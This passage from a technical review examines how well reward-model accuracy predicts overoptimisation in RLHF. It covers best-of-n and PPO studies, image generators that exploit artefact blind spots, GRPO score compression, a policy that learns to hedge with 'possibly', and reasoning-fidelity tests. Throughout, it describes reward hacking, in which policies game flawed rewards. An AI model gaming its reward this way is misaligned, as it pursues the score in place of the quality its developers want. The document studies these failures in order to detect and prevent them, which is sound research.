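As before, $s$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $k$ is the furthest point the experiment reached, at about 5.9 nats. $\gamma$ is 0 if the curves coincide. With the first policy, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.42 for the best reward model to 0.99 for the worst.

The name of $\gamma$ is misleading because $\gamma$ can be large even if the true reward never falls. In the normal-noise model, a reward model with 75% accuracy never causes overoptimisation, but half of every rise in its score is noise. If both rewards are in the same units, the true curve is always half as high as the proxy curve and $\gamma$ equals 1. So $\gamma$ measures how far the score overstates the gain in true reward, whether the true reward falls or only rises less than the score.

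Kim and colleagues found that $\gamma$ predicts performance well. Part of this relationship follows from how they calculate $\gamma$, because the share of correct answers under best-of-64 is close to being a point on the curve they use, at least on the same 500 problems. The relationship also held on separate questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, which is better evidence that $\gamma$ predicts performance.

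For PPO, $\gamma$ accounted for more than 70% of the variation between policies, but their scores varied little. The ten PPO runs with the first policy ended between 26.0% and 30.2% correct, whereas best-of-64 results for the 14 reward models ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%. With 500 problems, the margin of error on each score is about 4 points, almost as wide as the range of the PPO results.

### Which test pairs predict the outcome

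Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 model calls for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict it with less computation. They built 16 versions of a test from the same mathematics problems, varying where the right and wrong answers came from, how many there were, and how they calculated the score.

The table shows $r^2$ for six versions. $r^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to the other. The last column was calculated for this report from the published scores and covers the ten reward models used to train the first policy with PPO.

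| Right answers | Wrong answers | What counts | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ | $r^2$ with PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | Right beats wrong | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | Right beats wrong | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.41 | 0.40 |
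| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Right beats wrong | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every right answer beats every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The first row is RewardBench's mathematics test, and scores on it did not predict the result of optimisation. The correct solutions, written by people, skip steps and average 219 tokens, while the wrong answers are much longer, so a reward model can score well by preferring shorter answers. The smallest reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 95.1% on this version, but its score fell to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions. It was the worst of the 14 reward models at picking answers, and it produced the worst policy when used for training. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which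 scores each step of a solution, got 66.4% on the original version and produced the best policy.

This gap between accuracy and results is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because the test measured the wrong thing. Replacing the wrong answers with answers from various models raised $r^2$ from 0.18 to 0.82 without changing the scoring rule. Rewording a single answer in three styles, as the RM-Bench benchmark does, helped much less. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported that comparing one right answer with many wrong ones predicts results better than RewardBench does.

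Different tests best predict $\gamma$ and PPO results. The likely reason is that best-of-n keeps only the top-scoring output, so a single overrated wrong answer can ruin the result, and the strict scoring rule in the fifth row penalises that error. PPO learns from all the outputs it samples, which makes the share of correctly ranked pairs more relevant. Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, since a benchmark tuned to match $\gamma$ too closely becomes less useful. But $r^2$ values of 0.74 and 0.83 are hard to distinguish with ten reward models, and with the second policy the same two tests are closer, at 0.79 and 0.82.

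Wen and colleagues made similar changes to their test and found smaller effects. Using five outputs per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For the same total number of outputs, having more outputs per prompt was usually better than having more prompts. For the same amount of labelling work, extra outputs per prompt still helped with best-of-n, with diminishing returns, but made no clear difference with PPO. Taking the outputs from the policy itself didn't consistently help.

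The type of prompt mattered more for best-of-n than for PPO. Under best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the gain kept on mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt had correlations below 0.35. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with the gain on mathematics, perhaps because training on all the prompts at once lets each kind affect the others.

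Calibration measures how well the size of a score difference matches the chance that the ranking is right. It barely correlated with the result of optimisation, at 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. For best-of-n this makes sense, since doubling all of a reward model's scores would change its calibration but not which response scores highest.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a modified form of accuracy. If a reward model scores a worse output above a better one, but still below the average score of the policy's outputs, the measure doesn't count it as an error, because training will generally make the worse output less common anyway. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. The paper also tried giving less weight to outputs that the policy rarely produces, which didn't consistently help.

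### How hard these studies optimised

A policy can exploit a reward model's flaws only if the optimiser finds them, and most of these studies gave it little opportunity.

| Study | Best-of-n | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1,280 samples (6.2 nats) | PPO without a KL penalty |
| Malik and colleagues | 16 samples (1.8 nats) | PPO with a KL penalty, best checkpoint |
| Frick and colleagues | None for the trained policies | DPO on 16 outputs per prompt |
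| Kim and colleagues | 64 samples (3.2 nats), or 1,024 for $\gamma$ | PPO with a KL penalty |

Best-of-16 would not have exposed the rare flaw described earlier, because the true reward only began to fall after about 400 samples. That reward model would rank highly in a study of this kind, and the ranking would be accurate for anyone who draws 16 samples. The correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found therefore shows that accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is under mild optimisation, but it is not evidence about what happens under stronger optimisation.

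Reporting the best checkpoint has a similar effect. If one policy's score rises to 60 and stays there while another's rises to 60 and then falls to 40, both are reported as 60. The nine PPO runs with nearly identical results could include both kinds. Reporting the best checkpoint is a sensible way to measure what a careful developer could achieve, since they would also stop there. But it leaves out the decline that defines overoptimisation, and finding the best checkpoint requires a measure of quality other than the reward model.

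Overoptimisation can still appear early if a reward model is bad enough at a particular task. Frick and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 32 samples, which is only 2.5 nats, and on programming problems the answers that many reward models picked got worse as the number of samples grew. Accuracy partly predicted this, since Nemotron-4-340B-Reward correctly ranked 49% of pairs of correct and incorrect programs and InternLM2-7B-Reward 44%, which is no better than guessing. Both ranked at least 65% of pairs correctly in mathematics.

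Wen and colleagues optimised the hardest, and their results suggest that the most informative accuracy test depends on how hard one intends to optimise. Accuracy best predicted the result of best-of-n when measured on pairs of a middling and a poor output, and the result of PPO when measured on pairs of a very good and a middling output. They reason that PPO pushes the policy further, so mistakes among the best outputs matter more. Most benchmarks contain many pairs with an obviously bad answer, and these comparisons matter least once a policy has improved.

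They also repeated the PPO experiment with different KL penalties, which is the most direct test of whether accuracy predicts better when optimisation is milder. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain kept was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.50 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05, and 0.63 with 0.10. We would expect this pattern if accuracy on a fixed test becomes less predictive as the policy moves further from its starting point. However, the main experiment gave 0.61 for the same reward models without a penalty, so two measurements of the same setting differ by almost as much as the penalty's apparent effect. The most accurate proxy also became less likely to train the best policy as the penalty grew. Its policy's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank) fell from 0.52 to 0.38, not far above the 0.31 expected from a random choice.

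## Which errors optimisers find, and tests that look for them

A policy gains only from reward model errors that give high scores to outputs it can learn to produce. Misranking pairs of almost equally good pictures lowers a reward model's accuracy but gives the policy little to exploit. A reward model that ignores duplicated limbs may be hardly less accurate, but the policy can then produce them without being penalised. The rare flaw described earlier was a made-up example of this kind of error. Several research groups have looked for real ones, and some have tested whether fixing a particular kind of error reduces hacking.

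### A blind spot in image reward models

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues looked for errors that image reward models share. They trained Janus-Pro, a 1-billion-parameter image generator, for up to about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector.

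Each reward had its own side effects. HPSv2 led to vivid, over-saturated pictures in which objects were often missing or misplaced. The detector and the matching reward led to simple scenes built around the requested objects, and scores for visual appeal fell. But pictures from all four runs had broken structure, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

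To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as containing such an artefact. They counted how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
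| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Matching reward | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2 is 83.3% accurate on its own benchmark, HPDv2, but on these pairs it can't be distinguished from guessing, given a margin of error of about 7 points. ImageReward is nine points less accurate than HPSv2 on HPDv2 but 15 points more accurate on these pairs. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to this weakness.

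Similar accuracies in the table can also have different causes. The detector is 58% accurate because it gives both images the same score 71% of the time, though it is usually right when the scores differ. HPSv2 never ties, but its ranking is almost unrelated to the artefacts. Neither rewards a policy much for removing them. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA are worse, because they score the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain.

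Kao and colleagues found a similar weakness in HPSv3. When they scored an HPSv3-optimised image on separate criteria, it did well on surface quality but badly on structure and on matching the details of the prompt.

### Adding a penalty for the flaw

The last row of the table, ArtifactReward, is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. They ask an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the probability it assigns to "no" as the score. They left the model's weights unchanged and used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question repeatedly, based on the model's mistakes on about 200 sample images. The final version mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The 80% may overstate how well this works on other kinds of image, because the procedure tuned the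 question on a small sample.

They then repeated each training run with ArtifactReward added, using Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the realism of the results from 0 to 1.

| Trained on | Realism, 1B | With ArtifactReward | Realism, 7B | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
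| Matching reward | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The artefact test alone doesn't predict these results. Grounding DINO did slightly better on it than HPSv2 and the matching reward, but led to the least realistic images from the smaller generator. There are only three reward models here, and their test scores differ by less than the margin of error, so we shouldn't expect to see a correlation.

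The runs with ArtifactReward are better evidence because each pair tests the effect of adding a penalty for artefacts while keeping the same generator, prompts and main reward. When researchers instead compare many reward models, the ones that penalise artefacts may also differ in size, training data or how widely they spread their scores, and any of these could explain a better policy. Adding the penalty made images more realistic in all eight comparisons in the table, so the lack of one was probably one reason they were unrealistic before.

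However, adding a second reward also reduces the influence of the first. In the HPSv2 runs, adding Grounding DINO, which hardly responds to artefacts, raised realism by 0.03 for the smaller generator and 0.10 for the larger one. Adding ArtifactReward raised it by 0.12 and 0.19. So up to roughly half of the larger generator's improvement from ArtifactReward might have come from reducing HPSv2's influence, though most of the smaller one's probably did not.

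The table also shows that the artefacts don't always amount to overoptimisation. Training the smaller generator on HPSv2 made its images more realistic, though less so than they could have been. The larger generator started with better images, and the same training made them less realistic while GPT-4o's rating of their beauty rose from 0.55 to 0.65.

An experiment by Ban and colleagues is less encouraging about fixing errors one at a time. They trained the FLUX.2-dev image generator on their reward model and on rewards for following the prompt, then examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt specified another style. They built a detector for each fault and trained the generator again, cancelling any positive reward from the preference model whenever a detector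 found its fault in an image.

The new generator beat the original in 63.5% of comparisons, about the same as the 64.2% for the generator trained without the detectors. More of its wins came from clean text and faithfulness to the prompt, but it also had more clear losses, 234 out of 1,000 prompts instead of 204. Only 92 prompts were clear losses for both, so the detectors seem to have replaced some failures with others. Averaging the weights of the two generators worked better than either, with a win rate of 66.0%.

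How the detectors were used in the reward also mattered. When Ban and colleagues gave points for passing them, instead of only cancelling points for failing, the win rate fell to 52.6%. A generator can earn such points without making a better picture, so it can exploit the detector. Applying the detectors to every prompt, including those where the user might have wanted the supposed fault, also lowered the win rate, to 55.9%.

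These results don't contradict those for ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues did add as an ordinary reward. Hong and colleagues report large gains in realism, which ArtifactReward was designed to improve, while Ban and colleagues measured overall preference. Several rewards also already constrained the generator in the second study.

### Small score gaps

HPSv2's errors may not be the only reason that training on it goes wrong so early. Wang and colleagues, whose images deteriorated at about step 160, blame the way GRPO uses the scores. HPSv2 gives nearly identical scores to similar images for the same prompt, a problem they call score compression. Because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, it magnifies the tiny differences between scores.

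GRPO trains on rescaled scores called advantages. If four images score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If they score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages are the same. A gap of 0.001 therefore counts as much as a gap of 0.1, although the smaller gap is more likely to reflect a trivial feature of the images. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking.

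As evidence, they point out that hacking began earlier with HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward, whose scores vary more within a group. But this compares only two reward models, and UnifiedReward also did better on the artefact test, scoring 65% against HPSv2's 53%. The difference in when hacking began could come from score compression, the reward models' errors or both.

Their other evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which replacing UnifiedReward's scores with win rates (the share of the group that each image outscored) removed most of the unnatural darkening. The change also raised the generator's score on UniGenBench slightly, from 63.6 to 64.3.

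However, this doesn't show that compression was the problem, because win rates don't remove it. An image that leads by 0.0001 still wins its comparison outright, and GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. Win rates mainly change the advantage given to images with unusually high scores. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above the rest can have an advantage of up to 2.65. With win rates, the top image gets 1.53 however large its lead. The darkening may have eased because extreme images no longer received a larger advantage.

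Wang and colleagues got a much better result, 69.5, with a different reward model that compares two images directly. When they randomly reversed 10% of its comparisons during training, the score fell only to 67.9. Random errors like these lower a reward model's accuracy but give the policy no consistent feature to exploit.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Large score gaps can be meaningless too. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One, Skywork V1, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, so the 18-point gap doesn't reflect a difference in quality. Farah also scored lower than Jack Sock, who didn't win anything that year and got −18.8.

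They call this *oversensitivity*, and they split accuracy into two parts to measure it. Let $u$ be the true quality of an answer, $r$ its score, and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance below which a difference in scores counts as a tie:

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

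Most benchmarks contain only pairs in which one answer is better, so they measure only the first. To measure both, Viswanathan and colleagues used the ties section of RewardBench 2. They treated all correct answers to a question as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad, and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread of scores for that question. The table shows the results in percent, before and after the remedy described below.

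| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 42.4 | 97.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 45.2 | 96.0 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 41.4 | 82.6 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 35.4 | 85.4 | 56.0 |

All four are very good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they score equally good answers differently more than half the time. For comparison, two scores drawn uniformly at random from the whole range would differ by at most 10% of that range 19% of the time.

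A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be oversensitive. The one in the earlier example ranked every colour of the rainbow above every wrong answer, but its scores for the colours differed by up to a point. If the higher-scoring good answers share a feature, such as a cautious tone, the policy can learn to produce it. This is harmless as long as the answers stay good, but it becomes harmful if the feature is easier to learn than the task, or if the policy exaggerates it until the answers get worse.

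Razin and colleagues found that policies learn faster when a reward model's scores vary more. But Viswanathan and colleagues argue that this variation helps when it separates better answers from worse ones and hurts when it separates equally good ones. Reward variance includes both kinds of variation.

Their remedy, reward clustering, requires no retraining. They score each answer four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units, and use the variation between these scores to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then cluster answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other. Each answer's reward is the rank of its cluster, so answers in the same cluster get the same reward. Reward clustering made training about 15% slower.

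One experiment deliberately trained reward models to favour hedging. In most training pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct, but the label favoured the one that hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". With 20% of these pairs, a policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. In reply to a riddle, it eventually wrote "possibly" in sentence after sentence. The policy trained on clustered scores settled on a casino as its answer. With 10%, the raw scores did less damage. Because the researchers planted the preference for hedging, it is clear that the policy exploited it. A test made up only of right and wrong answers would have had no pairs that isolated this preference.

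The results with public reward models are more mixed. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on three benchmarks. Clustering improved the average by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they count none of the rest as significantly worse. But each average covers only three runs. For example, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average score on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one clustered run failed badly. This loss doesn't count as significant because the failed run left a standard deviation of 28.3. Some of the largest gains came with ArmoRM, where clustering prevented similar failures.

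### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Reward models that write out their reasoning offer another way to look for exploitable errors. *R-Align* gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is comforting and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A judge that picks the comforting reply because of its bullet points is right about this pair, but a policy can then score well by adding bullet points to any reply.

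To count how often this happens, the researchers first have Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation of why the better answer in each benchmark pair is better. On HelpSteer3, it bases the explanation on human annotators' comments. On the other two benchmarks, it is told only which answer won and has to infer why. Gemini 3 Pro then checks whether the reward model's own explanation contains the decisive points of the reference. The *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs on which the reward model's choice and reason are both right.

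RRM-32B, for example, chose correctly on 74.7% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, but 59.0% of those correct choices had the wrong reason, so its fidelity score is 30.6%. Qwen3-14B chose correctly on 74.1% and has a fidelity score of 44.5%. In the earlier comparison, the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

The correlations with policy quality mentioned earlier, 0.95 for fidelity and 0.37 for accuracy on HelpSteer3, are based on very few models. The published results cover six trained policies in detail, and the reported correlations match those six plus the collapsed policy from RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, too close to distinguish with six models. The evidence that fidelity predicts policy quality much better than accuracy therefore comes mostly from one bad reward model that fidelity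 identified and accuracy missed.

*R-Align* also includes an intervention, which is more convincing. The researchers trained two reward models from Qwen3-8B on the same data with the same algorithm. The first was rewarded for every correct choice, and the second only for correct choices with the right reason. Their accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, but the second has a fidelity score of 47.8% on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.4% for the first. The policy trained with the second averaged 59.7 over eight tests, and the policy trained with the first averaged 57.6. The gap was similar for the 14-billion-parameter versions, but there the second reward model was also more accurate.

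The method relies heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which writes the reference explanations and judges other explanations against them. Its judgements agreed well with people's in a check of 53 cases. A model's written explanation also may not reflect what determined its choice, and the test can't be used on models such as HPSv2 that output only a number.

### Measuring accuracy as the policy moves

Tests for artefacts, hedging or bad reasons find only the errors that someone thought to look for. A more general test measures the reward model's accuracy on whatever the policy now produces. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define this accuracy as the chance that the reward model and the true reward rank two outputs from the current policy the same way. In a toy problem where the policy only chose a point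 on a plane, the reward model was accurate at the start, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct this without new labels by retraining the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs the current policy is more likely to produce. In one summarisation experiment, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6% to 71.7%, as judged by a gold reward model. But it reached 67.5% when they kept the old reward model and only updated the reference policy in the KL penalty, so the reweighting probably accounts for a minority of the gain. In their language experiments, they also had to flatten the weights almost completely to keep them stable, so a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times more probable would count at most about 10% more. Old labels also provide little information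 about outputs that hardly occur in the old data.

Other studies have used problems with known answers to measure the reward's accuracy during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers compared these estimates with an answer key on all 25,600 samples from each run. The estimates were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The gap between reward and actual correctness did not grow as the policy changed.

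The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a contrasting run in which the policy earned a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. In another study the survey covers, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned no reward. Such a reward looks accurate only while the policy's wrong answers are varied, and training makes them less varied. It is unusual in that it changes with the policy, but it shows that high accuracy at the start of training may not last.

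For qualities without an answer key, someone has to ask people. A developer could do this as follows:

1. Train the policy against the reward model and save it at several KL distances from the starting policy, such as 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats.
2. Draw two outputs per prompt from each saved policy, and have people choose between them without knowing the scores.
3. Plot the reward model's accuracy against KL distance.
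4. Have people also compare outputs from neighbouring saved policies, to find out whether the true reward is still rising.

In the noise model from earlier, if the true reward and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best policy under a KL penalty has a higher average of both but the same spread. The reward model's accuracy is then the same at every distance, so the baseline for the plot is a flat line. A falling line suggests that the errors are more dangerous than those in the noise model.

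It doesn't prove this, because accuracy can also fall when a policy's outputs become more alike and the choices get harder. Best-of-n sampling has this effect even with harmless noise. With 64 samples, a reward model that judges about 75% of ordinary pairs correctly gets only roughly 63% of pairs of winning outputs right, although the true reward never declines. The fourth step matters for this reason. If the score has risen between two saved policies but people prefer outputs from the earlier one, the later policy is overoptimised. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* made a similar comparison using a gold judge instead of people. While the gold rating of one policy collapsed, as described earlier, the rating from its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972.

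To compare a strong reward model with a weak one, the developer would run the procedure once for each, with the same starting policy and optimiser. If low accuracy makes a reward model easier to exploit, the weak model's line should fall sooner, and people should start to prefer the earlier outputs at a shorter distance. With 1,000 labelled pairs per point on the plot, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Testing both reward models at five distances, including the shared starting point, would take about 9,000 pairs for the plot and another 8,000 to compare neighbouring policies. The total is far below the 137,000 comparisons used to train ImageReward.

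Developers who use iterated RLHF already collect suitable labels. If they score each new batch with the old reward model before retraining it, they can measure how accurate it is once the policy has moved that far from its starting point, with almost no extra work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of iterated RLHF.
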